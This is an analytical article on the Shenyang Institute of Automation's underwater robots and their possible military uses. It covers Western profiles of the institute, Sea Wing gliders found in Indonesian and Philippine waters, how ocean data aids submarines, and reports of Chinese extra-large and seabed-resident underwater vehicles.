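# The Shenyang Institute of Automation in Western analysis of Chinese military-civil fusion and autonomous systems

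## The institute and how analysts have profiled it

The Shenyang Institute of Automation (SIA), founded in 1958, is a robotics institute in Shenyang, the capital of Liaoning Province in north-eastern China. It belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS), which runs many of the country's research institutes, and is separate from the CAS Institute of Automation in Beijing. SIA's engineers built some of China's first industrial robots and have worked on underwater robots since the late 1970s. Because of its underwater vehicles, Western defence analysts and governments treat SIA as a place where civilian research serves the Chinese navy. This also raises questions about its role in autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

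The Shenyang Institute of Automation's *中国科学院沈阳自动化研究所2016-2017年校园招聘简章* (2016), a campus recruitment notice, lists more than 1,000 staff, about 450 graduate students and new contracts worth over 700 million yuan a year, a little over $100 million at the time. The institute hosted the State Key Laboratory of Robotics and owned a research ship. It told applicants that its research served the strategic needs of the economy and of national security. The contract figure is a total and does not show how much of the money came from the armed forces.

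Much of SIA's reputation inside China is industrial. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's First Industrial Robot* (2024), SIA developed the country's first industrial robot prototype in 1980. The SZJ-1, a "teach and playback" machine that repeats a movement after an operator has guided it through, followed in 1982. In 2000 Qu Daokui founded Siasun, a spin-off that sells factory robots to BMW, General Motors and others. The Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2020) credits Siasun with a leading share of the world market in mobile robots. The Bulletin also lists special-purpose machines that SIA's own scientists developed, including polar research robots, flying robots with rotors, power-line inspection robots and explosion-proof robots for counter-terrorism.

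### The underwater vehicles

An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) is any underwater craft without a crew. A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) is a UUV that a pilot steers from a ship, normally through a cable. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) carries out its mission without a cable or constant remote control. SIA also builds a hybrid, the ARV. Feng Xisheng, an SIA engineer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS scientists develop new concept underwater robots* (2006) that it combines features of the ROV and the AUV.

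Two other types come up often in Western writing. An underwater glider, such as SIA's Sea Wing, is a slow, long-endurance AUV that moves by changing its buoyancy, without a propeller. An extra-large UUV (XLUUV) is big enough to carry weapons or other large payloads over long distances. "Autonomous" in AUV means that the vehicle runs its own mission, which for a survey vehicle involves following a track, avoiding obstacles and coming back. An AUV becomes an autonomous weapon only if someone arms it and lets its software choose targets.

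Accounts of SIA's first underwater vehicle, the HR-01, disagree on when it was built and by whom. *Leviathan Wakes* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, dates it to 1981 and credits SIA. Gorwitz's *Chinese Deep Sea Manned Submersible Research and Technology* (2012), which draws on the scientific literature, places its assembly in 1986 at what is now Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The university's engineers were responsible for the structure, propulsion and hydraulics, while SIA's worked on information transmission and control. The two dates could mark the start and completion of one project, though neither Fedasiuk nor Gorwitz suggests this. The division of labour matters more than the dates because, on Gorwitz's account, SIA was only one of the HR-01's builders.

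Gorwitz also describes SIA's partners on its next vehicles. SIA and the Shanghai university spent four years on the Explorer, China's first deep-sea AUV, and tested it in the South China Sea in 1994. It could dive to 1,000 metres. The 863 Program, a state high-technology plan begun in 1986, funded the work. SIA worked with the Institute of Marine Technology Problems of the Russian Academy of Sciences on the CR-01 in 1995. The vehicle was designed to reach 6,000 metres, and it reached 5,200 in a trial that August. It moved at two knots, could work for up to eight hours at a time, and surveyed metal-bearing nodules on the Pacific floor. The same two institutes produced a more manoeuvrable successor, the CR-02, in 1999. SIA's researchers wrote in *From Remotely Operated Vehicles to Autonomous Undersea Vehicles* (2000) that they saw AUVs as the centre of the field.

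SIA's later vehicles went deeper. Zhu Mingyu of China News Service reported in August 2016 that Haidou, a 260-kilogram test vehicle, had reached 10,767 metres in the Mariana Trench. Its successor, Haidou-1, reached 10,907 metres there in May 2020, a Chinese record. SIA's Qianlong ("Hidden Dragon") AUVs search for deep-sea resources, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *CAS Science and Technology Promotion and Development Prize 2021* (2021) honoured the team for that application. The more recent Wenhai-1 combines autonomous cruising with remote-controlled sampling at depths of up to 6,000 metres. SIA delivered it in 2022 to the Qingdao Institute of Marine Geology, part of the China Geological Survey, according to Xinhua's *Chinese institute develops underwater robot for deep-sea surveys* (2022).

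### Military-civil fusion and the institute's two descriptions of itself

All of those published missions are civilian, so the case for a military role rests on two general ideas, military-civil fusion and dual-use technology. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese state strategy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and it includes much of what goes into an AUV. For example, a sonar that maps the seabed for geologists can also map it for submariners. SIA's own researchers acknowledge this overlap in a review of Chinese deep-sea AUVs, *我国深海自主水下机器人的研究现状* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which lists national defence alongside ocean science and engineering as a field in which countries widely use UUVs.

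Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes how military-civil fusion works at sea. Erickson teaches at the China Maritime Studies Institute of the US Naval War College, and the commission advises Congress. China has the world's largest fleet of oceanographic research ships, and their maps help guide submarines. Members of the Academies of Sciences and Engineering, with generous state support, lead work on robots, submersibles and seabed stations that the armed forces can draw on. One example is the seabed lander, a platform that stays on the bottom for long periods and that Erickson thinks could be used to place weapons at chokepoints in advance.

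Zhu listed two landers, Tianya and Haijiao, that SIA helped to develop for the 2016 trench expedition, which was scientific. Erickson's argument concerns a national system in which hundreds of bodies take part. Military use of SIA's work is more likely than it would be in a country without such a system, but this is not evidence that any particular vehicle went to the navy.

The Shenyang Institute of Automation (SIA) has two rather different descriptions of its underwater work on its website. *水下机器人研究室*, the page of its Marine Robotics Department, lists the department's fields as rescue and salvage, ocean resources, oil and gas engineering, and marine science, and does not mention defence. The department has about 90 staff.

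The Shenyang Institute of Automation's *海洋信息技术装备中心* covers a different unit, the Center of Marine Information Technology and Engineering, and is much franker. The centre claims a first prize in the national defence science and technology awards. In Chinese, it also claims an important contribution to *guofang jianshe*, the building up of national defence, which the English version translates as "national security". The centre lists research on AUVs, from man-portable to large-displacement, and on unmanned surface vessels. It also lists "underwater pre-deployed systems", which it does not explain, separately from its seabed observation systems. Its technologies include target identification and tracking, autonomous command and control, and swarm intelligence.

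This is better evidence of defence work than anything in the general literature on fusion, because SIA itself names a defence award. It is hard to judge how much better, since the centre gives neither the winning project nor the year. A "target" in underwater sensing may be a submarine, a wreck or a pipeline. The centre also says its AUVs are widely used to survey seabed resources and observe the ocean.

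Besides these two units, the organisation chart of the Shenyang Institute of Automation (SIA) lists a marine robotics innovation centre, a laboratory whose Chinese name translates as "intelligent unmanned underwater equipment", and a centre for manufacturing marine equipment. The administrative side includes a confidentiality department. Classified contracts would require one, but it is weak evidence of them because an institute with industrial clients has other secrets to protect. SIA's leaders have been open about the general aim. When CAS launched a robotics innovation institute in Shenyang under SIA's director, Yu Haibin, he said it would work on technology for national security and deep-sea research, according to Shine's *CAS opens robotics institute in Shenyang*.

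### Three profiles, 2016 to 2026

Defense Group Inc., a US research contractor, wrote the first of the main Western profiles in *China's Industrial and Military Robotics Development* (2016), a study for the same US-China commission. Its analysts named SIA a leading body in UUV research and covered Siasun and nanorobotics elsewhere in the study. One of their sources on SIA was the institute's website, whose address now hosts the page of the Center of Marine Information Technology and Engineering.

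Fedasiuk's article followed in 2021 and drew on a wider range of Chinese material: advertisements from defence companies, research papers, writings from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and information that the state institutes had released about themselves. Fedasiuk concluded that three developers dominated the field: SIA; the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation (CSIC), a state group that has since merged into its sister company, CSSC; and Harbin Engineering University (HEU), which has close defence ties. Fedasiuk also found many smaller developers, with more than 48 universities and 45 companies hosting major projects.

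In February 2026, Horowitz (2026), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the commission in *China's Undersea Strategy* that three major state-owned institutes took part in China's UUV programme. Horowitz named only two, CSIC's 701 Research Institute and SIA, and did not mention HEU in that passage. Horowitz described SIA as following a "parallel track" to the shipbuilders through its Qianlong AUVs and the Sea Wing programme.

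Three profiles in ten years all place SIA near the top, but they are less independent than they appear. Horowitz's 2026 testimony cites only Fedasiuk's article for its material on SIA, and the figures of 48 universities and 45 companies come from the same article. The testimony therefore adds a more prominent speaker and a later date, but no new evidence about the institute.

It also adds a mistake, or at least a claim that its footnote does not support. Horowitz credits the Qianlong vehicles with Chinese records for depth and endurance, but Fedasiuk credits them with no records and attributes the 2020 records for depth and distance to Haidou-1 and another SIA vehicle, the Sea Whale 2000. The Qianlong vehicles may have held some earlier record, though Haidou had already passed 10,000 metres in 2016.

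Fedasiuk's article also contains errors. Its profile of CSIC lists the Sea Wing glider as a CSIC product, but a later passage on reconnaissance attributes it to SIA. The second attribution appears to be correct, since Zhu's 2016 report names SIA as the developer. Fedasiuk also identifies SIA's "Computer Vision Group" as the unit at the forefront of unmanned technology. SIA's organization chart shows no department of that name and places underwater work in the marine units. The group may exist inside a larger laboratory, but the article is still a misleading starting point for a reader who wants to know which part of SIA builds vehicles, and for whom.

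None of this overturns the central finding. Defense Group's analysts and Fedasiuk reached it five years apart, and the vehicles exist. But both relied in part on what SIA publishes about itself, which is probably misleading. SIA has reason to stress its firsts when it competes for grants and recruits (its recruitment notice claims more than twenty in robotics), and to leave out any defence contracts. A profile based on such sources may well overstate SIA's rank and understate its military business.

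### From capability to use

Websites and papers are good evidence of what SIA can build and with whom, but much poorer evidence of who ordered a vehicle, who received it and what the owner did with it. Wenhai-1 is an exception, with a delivery date and a named customer, a geological institute.

Fedasiuk handles the gap by working from missions. The article uses PLA writings and research papers to identify the tasks that the PLA Navy seems to want AUVs for, then lists vehicles that might suit each one. It puts Sea Wing under surveying and reconnaissance, Qianlong 1 and 2 under mine warfare as examples of medium and large platforms, and Haidou-1 and the Sea Whale 2000 under anti-submarine warfare. The research that recommends using UUVs for mine warfare comes from CSIC's 710 Research Institute, which makes mines, and Fedasiuk cites nothing from SIA on laying them. The article lists the Qianlong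 because of its size, but a hurried reader could easily mistake it for a minelayer.

Fedasiuk describes China's AUV fleet in 2021 as mostly early experiments and prototypes, and judges that target recognition was not yet reliable enough to find submarines, let alone attack them. Horowitz calls the testimony's conclusions "necessarily tentative" because so little information is public.

China's large underwater vehicles have advanced since 2021, but their link to SIA is no clearer. Horowitz describes the AJX-002, an XLUUV of 17 to 20 metres that China paraded in September 2025, and two designs of about 40 metres in trials in the South China Sea. Vehicles of that size could carry torpedoes or mines. Horowitz does not attribute any of them to SIA. The institute's interest in large-displacement AUVs makes some contribution plausible, but the profiles contain no firmer evidence.

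### The comparison with Harbin Engineering University

HEU has a more explicit military connection than SIA. It began as a shipbuilding institute and has developed its "Smart Water" series of AUVs since 1991, according to Fedasiuk. In 2016 Defense Group's analysts found a national defence laboratory for military underwater vehicles at HEU, but described no such laboratory in their UUV entry on SIA. Harbin Engineering University's *Key Laboratory of Underwater Robot Technology* (2017) gives the laboratory's mission as developing naval equipment, such as underwater robots, to meet the nation's needs in naval construction and the ocean economy.

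HEU states a standing mission, while SIA's nearest equivalent, the defence prize and the line about national defence on its marine centre's page, concerns past contributions. Analysts who group the two institutions together are right about their technical rank, but the grouping can obscure a difference in how directly each is tied to the navy.

The difference between SIA and HEU has limits, because they work together. Cociani reported in *China deploys new Haidou-1 deepwater AUV*, for the defence publisher Janes, that Haidou-1 was a joint project of SIA, HEU and another CAS body, the Xi'an Institute of Optics and Precision Mechanics. SIA and HEU may also have an older tie. Gorwitz describes Feng Xisheng, the Explorer's general designer, as a professor at HEU, while CAS places Feng at SIA. Feng may have held both posts, or one of the descriptions may be wrong.

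On its 2020 expedition, Haidou-1 took samples, laid markers on the seabed and gathered geological and biological data. It was also reportedly the first vehicle to use Chinese-made systems for precise acoustic positioning at great depth and for combining data from several sensors, both of which would be useful on a naval vehicle. Cociani does not specify what each partner supplied. HEU's naval engineers may have learned a good deal from the project or may have already had the expertise.

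## Sea Wing gliders recovered in Southeast Asian waters

Most of the physical evidence of where SIA's vehicles end up comes from fishermen. Between 2016 and 2020 they recovered five Sea Wing gliders, one in Vietnam and four in Indonesia, and at the end of 2024 a fisherman in the Philippines recovered a very similar vehicle. Naval analysts took notice because several of the finds were near sea lanes that Chinese submarines could use to reach the Indian Ocean. The finds are much stronger evidence of who designed the gliders than of who launched them or why.

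### How a Sea Wing moves and reports

The Sea Wing, *Haiyi* in Chinese, travels by changing its volume. *Model-Aided Localization and Navigation for Underwater Gliders Using Single-Beacon Travel-Time Differences* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a paper from SIA, describes the mechanism. To dive, the glider drains hydraulic oil from an external bladder, which reduces its volume while its weight stays the same. The battery pack slides forward to tip the nose down, and the wings turn part of the fall into forward motion. At the bottom of the dive, the glider returns oil to the bladder, shifts the battery aft and climbs at a slant. A tail rudder corrects the heading against the current.

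Gliding is slow but uses very little energy. *Improving the Real-time Marine Forecasting of the Northern South China Sea* (Peng, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment in the South China Sea in which one dive to about 1,000 metres and back took some four hours and covered at most about 4 kilometres. At that rate, a glider would cover at most about 24 kilometres a day, which fits the 60-day endurance and 1,500-kilometre range given in Shephard Media's *Salvaged sea glider shows wide extent of Chinese surveillance*.

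The basic instrument is a CTD sensor, which measures conductivity (used to calculate salinity), temperature and depth. Covert Shores' *Chinese Sea Wing (Haiyi) ocean glider* (2020), a page by the naval analyst H I Sutton, lists the manufacturer's optional sensors for turbulence, cloudiness, chlorophyll, oxygen and nitrate, and optional acoustic equipment, including current profilers and hydrophones (underwater microphones).

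GPS does not work under water, so the glider fixes its position only when it surfaces. Between fixes, its software estimates its track from depth and compass readings. Dividing the distance between the estimated and actual surfacing points by the duration of the dive gives the average current, so the glider can measure currents without a current meter. It also transmits its data from the surface, through a long antenna. After a four-hour dive, the oldest readings are hours old, although Taipei Times (2021) described the transmission of data on currents as real-time. A Sea Wing has modest autonomy, since it tries to hold a preset course. It also has little carrying capacity.

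### Who designed it and who makes it

Wong's *Underwater gliders found in Indonesian Waters*, an analysis for Janes, names SIA as the gliders' developer and Deepfar Ocean Technologies, a Tianjin company, as their manufacturer and seller. Shephard Media credits the design to Tianjin University. Wright's *Indonesia and China Face Off Over Increasing Maritime Intrusions* (2021), written for the security firm Recorded Future, credits it to Deepfar.

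Wong is almost certainly right about the design. Sun and colleagues name SIA as the developer, as do Peng and colleagues, and both teams included SIA engineers. Tianjin University developed another glider, the Petrel, according to China Daily's *Chinese underwater glider 'Petrel' sets new duration records*. Its Chinese name, *Haiyan*, is easy to confuse with *Haiyi*, and Deepfar's Tianjin address may have added to the confusion. It is less clear who manufactured the gliders, since Peng and colleagues say that SIA's own laboratory built the ones they used in 2018.

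Deepfar has closer documented ties to the armed forces than SIA's glider team does. Wright reports that its head and main shareholder, Wei Jiancang, is a former PLA officer and that the company has supplied the PLA since it was founded in 2013. In 2019 it also agreed to build an underwater drone laboratory with a military-civil fusion centre. Wright does not report a sale of Sea Wings to the PLA. But because the glider has a commercial manufacturer, a Sea Wing could belong to SIA, another institute, a ministry or a navy.

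### The finds of 2016 to 2020

The fullest list is in Sutton's *Underwater Drone Incidents Point to China’s Expanding Intelligence Gathering*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. It begins with a glider found near Quang Ngai in Vietnam on 16 November 2016 and continues with four in Indonesia.

| Date | Place | Size | Markings | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
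| 12 February 2019 | Bangka Island | None given | None given | RUSI: Sea Wing |
| 23 March 2019 | Riau Islands | Same type as Selayar, according to Wong | "Sea Wing" and SIA's name, in Chinese | RUSI and Wong: Sea Wing |
| 22 January 2020 | Masalembu Islands | Same type as Selayar, according to Wong | Reportedly Chinese writing | RUSI and Wong: Sea Wing |
| 20 December 2020 | Selayar Island | 2.25 m long, 50 cm wingspan, 175 kg | Probably none | RUSI and Wong: Sea Wing, from clear photographs |

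Counts of the Indonesian finds differ because Wong and several news reports leave out the one from Bangka. Only Sutton lists that find, so it has the weakest support, though nothing contradicts it. A blue object that washed up in the Anambas Islands in January 2021 had Chinese markings and a propeller, according to Tempo's *Yet Another Chinese Underwater Drone Found in Indonesian Waters* (2021). The propeller means it was not a glider, so it does not belong in the count.

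A label is the most direct link between a glider and SIA. Huang writes in the South China Morning Post report *China's underwater drones seized in Indonesia expose tech* that the Selayar glider bore SIA's name, but Shephard Media, Wright and The Maritime Executive's *Fisherman Catches Underwater Drone With Chinese Characteristics* all call it unmarked. Huang probably confused it with the Riau glider, which did have a label. Huang also quotes an analyst who places the find in the Sunda Strait, off the other end of Java. Only the Riau glider has a well-supported SIA label. The attribution of the others rests on their shape, which Sutton considers distinctive enough to identify them confidently.

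The Maritime Executive also found the Selayar glider's mostly black hull suspicious, since operators paint nearly all civilian vehicles in bright colours. But the hull could be dark because its paint wore off, since Sutton took the yellow paint left on the Masalembu glider as a sign that it was fairly new.

### The Philippine drones

Philippine fishermen handed five underwater drones to the navy between 2022 and 2024. The first came from Pasuquin in July 2022, and others followed from Zambales that September, Calayan Island in August 2024 and Initao in October 2024. Only the fifth has a plausible published link to SIA. A fisherman caught it on 30 December 2024 off San Pascual, in the central province of Masbate.

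The glider caught by a fisherman in the Philippines was yellow with black wings and bore the markings HY-119 and HY-L0119. *Chinese Underwater Sea Glider Drone Caught By Fisherman In The Philippines*, published by the US defence news site TWZ, judged it virtually identical on the outside to the Indonesian gliders. Regional police, relying on internet research, said that HY-119 referred to a Chinese navigation and communication system. "HY" could equally stand for *Haiyi* or *Haiyan*, so the identification rests only on the good visual match.

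Reports differ on the size of the glider found off Masbate. TWZ gives a length of about 2 metres, while Manila Bulletin's *Analysis of submersible drone found off Masbate's coast* cites Philippine Navy figures of 3.5 metres in length, 24 centimetres in diameter and 94 kilograms. A glider must weigh about as much as the water it displaces, and a tube 24 centimetres wide and 2 metres long displaces roughly 93 kilograms of seawater, close to the reported weight. The longer figure may include the antenna. The Indonesian navy's figure of 175 kilograms for the Selayar glider looks too high, because a hull about 2 metres long would have to be more than 30 centimetres across to displace that much water.

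The navy presented its findings in April 2025. Its spokesman, Rear Admiral Roy Vincent Trinidad, put the likelihood that China had deployed the drones at 55 to 80 per cent, according to Manila Bulletin's *Sea drones found in PH waters 'likely’ deployed by China* (2025). Nepomuceno's *Drones found in PH waters 2022-2024 possibly from China* (2025) reported that Jonathan Malaya of the National Security Council called their Chinese origin conclusive. The two statements are compatible, since another party could have deployed drones made in China. Both relied on forensic work on three of the five drones, and the San Pascual results were still pending.

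The Pasuquin and Calayan drones had acoustic vector sensors, which measure a sound's direction as well as its strength and are therefore useful for listening for vessels. The Calayan drone also had a China Telecom SIM card. ABS-CBN's *Captured underwater drone sent messages to China* (2025) took the card as evidence that the drone had sent a signal to China, but Trinidad said that the card's last contact "was in mainland China". That contact could have occurred when a technician tested the card ashore before launch. None of the components Trinidad described came from SIA.

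### The Lombok device of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 a fisherman found a torpedo-shaped object, 3.7 metres long and about 65 centimetres across, near the Lombok Strait. It bore the logo of the shipbuilding group CSIC. SOFX's *Indonesian Fisherman Recovers Chinese UUV in Lombok Strait* (2026) called it an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) and grouped it with the earlier gliders.

Sutton disagreed. Covert Shores' *Chinese Moored Underwater Sensor* identifies the object as the main body of a moored system from CSIC's 710 Research Institute, which makes mines. Lines to an anchor hold the body 80 to 300 metres below the surface for up to a year. It measures currents, temperature and salinity, and carries an acoustic sensor for sound and "target information". Small buoys float up from its back to send the data to satellites. Sutton's identification is more convincing because it matches a known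 design and explains the rings at both ends.

The device is therefore not evidence about SIA, but it does involve CAS, whose Institute of Oceanology tested it in 2016 and reportedly received data from the western Pacific for 190 days. Because a naval weapons institute developed the device and a civilian institute tested it, it is a clearer case of military-civil overlap than any of the Sea Wing finds.

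Indonesian officials believed the object measured ocean currents, according to The Star's *Three mysterious missile-like objects found in Indonesian waters* (2026). China's foreign ministry said research equipment sometimes drifts into other countries' waters after a malfunction. It saw "no need for excessive interpretation or suspicion", according to OODA Loop's *Device found near Bali and Lombok identified as Chinese undersea monitoring system*. Two weeks later, a yellow, finned object marked "Aug-05" washed ashore on Kangean Island, north of the strait. Its colour and shape suggest a glider, but police had not identified it when The Star reported the find.

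### What the data is worth to a submarine

In *China's Undersea Warfare* (2023), Kirchberger, a naval analyst at Kiel University, explained to the US-China commission why such modest measurements interest navies. Besides seabed maps, submarine crews need data on salinity and temperature layers to calculate how sound will travel. Almost any civilian survey of a sea area can therefore become dual-use. Kirchberger adds that Chinese researchers acknowledge this in print, and names gliders among the platforms that could contribute.

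The physics is simple enough to work through. A standard formula, which the acoustician Herman Medwin published in 1975, gives the speed of sound in seawater, *c*, in metres per second:

c = 1449.2 + 4.6T − 0.055T² + 0.00029T³ + (1.34 − 0.010T)(S − 35) + 0.016z

Here *T* is the temperature in degrees Celsius, *S* the salinity in parts per thousand and *z* the depth in metres. Take a tropical sea with a salinity of 34 throughout, at 28 °C on the surface and 10 °C at 300 metres:

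- Surface: 1449.2 + 128.8 − 43.1 + 6.4 − 1.1 + 0 = 1,540.2 m/s
- 300 metres: 1449.2 + 46.0 − 5.5 + 0.3 − 1.2 + 4.8 = 1,493.6 m/s

Sound travels about 47 metres per second slower at a depth of 300 metres than at the surface. The colder water alone lowers the speed by about 51 metres per second, while the higher pressure raises it by nearly 5. Salinity has less effect, changing the speed by a little over 1 metre per second for each part per thousand.

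A 3 per cent drop in the speed of sound between the surface and 300 metres is enough to bend a sonar beam. The upper edge of the beam, in warmer water, travels faster than the lower edge, so the beam turns downwards. By Snell's law, the cosine of the beam's angle to the horizontal, divided by the speed of sound, stays constant along its path. A beam that starts out level at the surface therefore points about 14 degrees downwards by the time it reaches 300 metres. If the speed falls evenly with depth, it reaches that depth 2.4 kilometres from the sonar. It passes 100 metres at a range of 1.4 kilometres, and beyond that range a submarine at 100 metres is above the beam, in a shadow zone that no direct sound from the sonar reaches.

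In real seas, wind often mixes the top layer to an even temperature, and the increase in pressure with depth then bends sound gently back towards the surface. Below the layer, sound bends down, leaving a gap between the two paths where a submarine can hide. The submarine is hard to detect there but not invisible, because some sound still reaches the gap by scattering or bouncing off the seabed, and a ship can lower a sonar beneath the layer. The layer's depth changes with place and season, and knowing it helps submarine captains choose where to hide and their hunters choose where to listen.

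Water density also affects a submarine's handling. The Strategist's *Someone is showing a lot of underwater interest in Indonesia’s straits* points out that a change in salinity, or an internal wave in these straits, can make a submarine rise or sink suddenly. The Lombok Strait is more than 250 metres deep, which makes it one of the region's few suitable passages for a submerged submarine.

### Reconnaissance or research

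Sutton's case for naval reconnaissance rests largely on the apparent lack of Indonesian permission. All four gliders found in Indonesia were in territorial waters, where a foreign survey needs the country's consent. An operator with consent would normally ask for its glider back, yet the Indonesian navy put the Selayar glider on public display without knowing whose it was. Sutton concludes it is plausible that China sent the gliders to gather strategic data and accepted that it would lose some. Wong, quoted in The Standard's *Underwater surveillance drone recovered in Indonesia linked to China*, adds that no known Chinese scientific survey used such gliders in or near Indonesian waters in 2020, and expects the Chinese military to use the data in any case.

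Sources in China also support this reading. Sutton cites a 2017 South China Morning Post report that gliders could help track foreign submarines. Sun and colleagues, who are engineers at SIA, call gliders well suited to a "persistent underwater surveillance system".

But an unauthorised glider may also have been lost by its operator. In December 2019 the survey ship Xiangyanghong 06 launched 12 Sea Wings in the eastern Indian Ocean. TWZ's *Indonesian Fisherman Caught What Appears To Be A Chinese Underwater Drone* cites early reports of 14 and questions whether currents could carry a disabled glider from there to Selayar. The main current through the Makassar Strait runs south from the Pacific, so a glider lost to the north could more plausibly have drifted to the island. However, Wright cites reports that the Selayar glider was still moving, with a light blinking, when the fisherman found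 it, which suggests that it was not simply drifting.

Wright also tries, less successfully, to identify the ship that launched the glider. Xiangyanghong 06 switched off its tracking signal north of the Sulu Sea on 18 December 2020, and Wright treats the timing as strong evidence of a link. But the fisherman found the glider two days later off Selayar, roughly 2,000 kilometres to the south, which is too far for a glider to travel in that time and probably too far for a survey ship.

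Indonesian officials disagreed on how to respond. The navy's chief of staff, Admiral Yudo Margono, said the device could collect militarily useful data but was not equipped to spy on ship movements, according to The Maritime Executive. He gave the navy's hydrographers a month to investigate and hoped the GPS unit would show where the device came from. The foreign ministry chose to wait for the results. The governor of South Sulawesi, Nurdin Abdullah, immediately accused China and said the province had protested to the Chinese embassy.

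Scientists and navies use much the same gliders, so the type of vehicle does not show whether its use was scientific or military. Gliders have been part of the Global Ocean Observing System since 2016, according to *Exploring ocean data*, a review of ocean data collection. The US Navy owns at least 150, and a Chinese naval vessel seized one in the South China Sea in December 2016.

A maker's label does not identify the operator either. The Lowy Institute's *No flag, no crew, no rights* notes that the CSIC logo on the Lombok device does not show whether a company or the state was using it. Similarly, SIA's name on the Riau glider's hull shows where the design came from, but a Deepfar customer or a survey ship operator could have launched it.

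SIA sometimes takes part in operations. It supplied the 14 Sea Wings for the 2018 experiment near the Xisha (Paracel) Islands, which China and Vietnam both claim, and its engineers co-wrote the resulting study. The gliders' readings reduced the error in forecasts of water temperature down to 1,000 metres by 28 to 31 per cent. Peng and colleagues present this as a benefit to navigation, fishing and marine engineering, but better temperature forecasts also improve sonar forecasts. Other researchers can obtain the glider data by cooperating with SIA.

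## What the institute's scientists have said about military and autonomous vehicles

The clearest link between SIA and armed underwater vehicles comes from Lin Yang, its director of marine technology equipment. In July 2018, Lin confirmed to the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, that China was developing extra-large unmanned underwater vehicles (XLUUVs) to counter American ones. Five years later, the same newspaper reported that a team under another SIA scientist, Xu Huixi, was testing a weapon that could wait on the deep seabed. In both cases, the coverage based on the scientists' words went further than those words support.

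### The 912 Project

Defense One's *China's Robot Subs Will Lean Heavily on AI* (2018) described Lin as the head of the 912 Project, a classified programme to develop a new generation of military underwater robots by 2021. In Warrior Maven's *China's Navy Could Soon Have a New Weapon to Kill Navy Submarines*, the journalist Zachary Keck called Lin a chief scientist of the project and noted that 2021 was the centenary of the Chinese Communist Party.

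The interview appeared in Chen's *China military develops robotic submarines to launch a new era*, which listed reconnaissance, minelaying and suicide attacks on enemy ships among the planned missions. The vehicles would dock like ordinary submarines, run on diesel-electric power and have a cargo bay that could hold surveillance equipment, missiles or torpedoes. They could also scout for crewed submarines or act as decoys.

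Matriano (2018), in *Chinese military creates AI submarines to challenge ‘strategic advantage’*, relayed Lin's few quoted words for a Philippine news site. "Yes, we are doing it," Lin said, calling the XLUUVs a "countermeasure" to similar American vehicles. Lin declined to give specifications because they were "sensitive" and said an announcement would come "sooner or later, but not now". Chen attributes the information about the missions to "scientists involved" in the projects. An unnamed researcher on a separate project said the vehicles would carry no nuclear weapons and would be cheap to produce in large numbers.

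Later accounts confused these speakers. Defense One attributed the list of missions to Lin. Asia Times said that the researchers came from SIA and were stationed at a test centre for surface drone boats in Zhuhai, an unlikely base for a submarine project. Lin's confirmation is good evidence that SIA had a senior role in a military XLUUV programme. The evidence for the torpedoes and suicide attacks is weaker, since the people who described them may have worked elsewhere.

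Chen's sources said the vehicles are "by design capable of completing missions without human intervention", but that commanders will make the final decision on whether to attack. These statements are easy to reconcile for a reconnaissance mission but harder for an attack, because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. To get a commander's approval, a submerged vehicle would have to raise an antenna or stay within range of an acoustic link, and either could reveal its position.

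Chen's wording would also fit a case in which a commander decides before the vehicle leaves port, by ordering it to attack any enemy warship in a given area. A human would then have decided to attack, but the vehicle would choose the target, which makes it an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. The wording fits Keck's stricter reading too, that an officer must approve an attack on another ship. Keck added that this was the position "at least for now".

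### A signal to the United States

Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was struck that a senior scientist would discuss a classified programme in an English-language newspaper. Kania reasoned that Lin must have had official permission, unless Lin was about to face charges under China's security laws. Kania thought the purpose was signalling and deterrence, and advised that such accounts "should be assessed critically but taken seriously", according to Defense One. Keck inferred from this that China may have wanted the programme to look more advanced than it was.

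The choice of newspaper fits this reading. Shephard Media's *China harbours ‘giant’ unmanned submarine aspirations* described the South China Morning Post as a paper that often gets exclusive access when that benefits the Chinese authorities.

The Chinese military seemed to respond within days. Asia Times reported that it had dismissed the foreign coverage as "overblown and confrontational", but the only Chinese sources the article then quoted were the Global Times, a state-run newspaper in Beijing, and an unnamed naval expert cited in that newspaper. The expert said that even if one of the submarines had reached the experimental phase, it was "still far from actual deployment", which questioned the timetable but did not deny that the project existed. The Global Times separately remarked that China was one of many countries developing unmanned submarines, and Asia Times interpreted this as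 a tacit admission of the project.

If Kania is right, the interview is poor evidence of performance, because a government that wants to deter has reason to exaggerate. It is still fairly good evidence that SIA was involved. The authorities would want a believable speaker, and if SIA had no part in the work, they could have chosen someone from a shipbuilder or a naval university.

### Abyss

Chen reported in *Could China surprise enemies with weapon that lies in wait* (2023) that SIA scientists were testing the prototype of a deep-sea weapon system called Abyss. It consists of a docking station on the seabed and a car-sized AUV with quiet propulsion. A remote signal activates the AUV when a target is in range. After its mission, the AUV returns to the station, sends back its data, recharges and becomes dormant again.

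According to the South China Morning Post, the prototype could work at depths of up to 11,000 metres and had passed several rounds of sea tests at undisclosed locations by December 2022. It had so far been used mainly for research. A later military version would be larger and more powerful and would stay on the seabed for up to a year, twice as long as the prototype. The depth is believable, since SIA's Haidou-1 had already dived almost as deep.

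Chen's source was a paper by Xu's team in the journal *Robot*. It is almost certainly Xu, Lü and colleagues (2023), *Research Status and Development Trends of Deep-sea Long-term Resident Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*, which matches in lead author, journal, year and subject. This review explains how resident AUVs work, surveys their applications, compares Chinese and foreign systems, and sets out the unsolved problems, from docking to recharging. The abstract gives long-term monitoring of the marine environment as the purpose and mentions neither Abyss nor weapons. The Chinese version, on the Shenyang Institute of Automation's website for the journal, gives the same purpose, so the English abstract is not a softened version for foreign readers.

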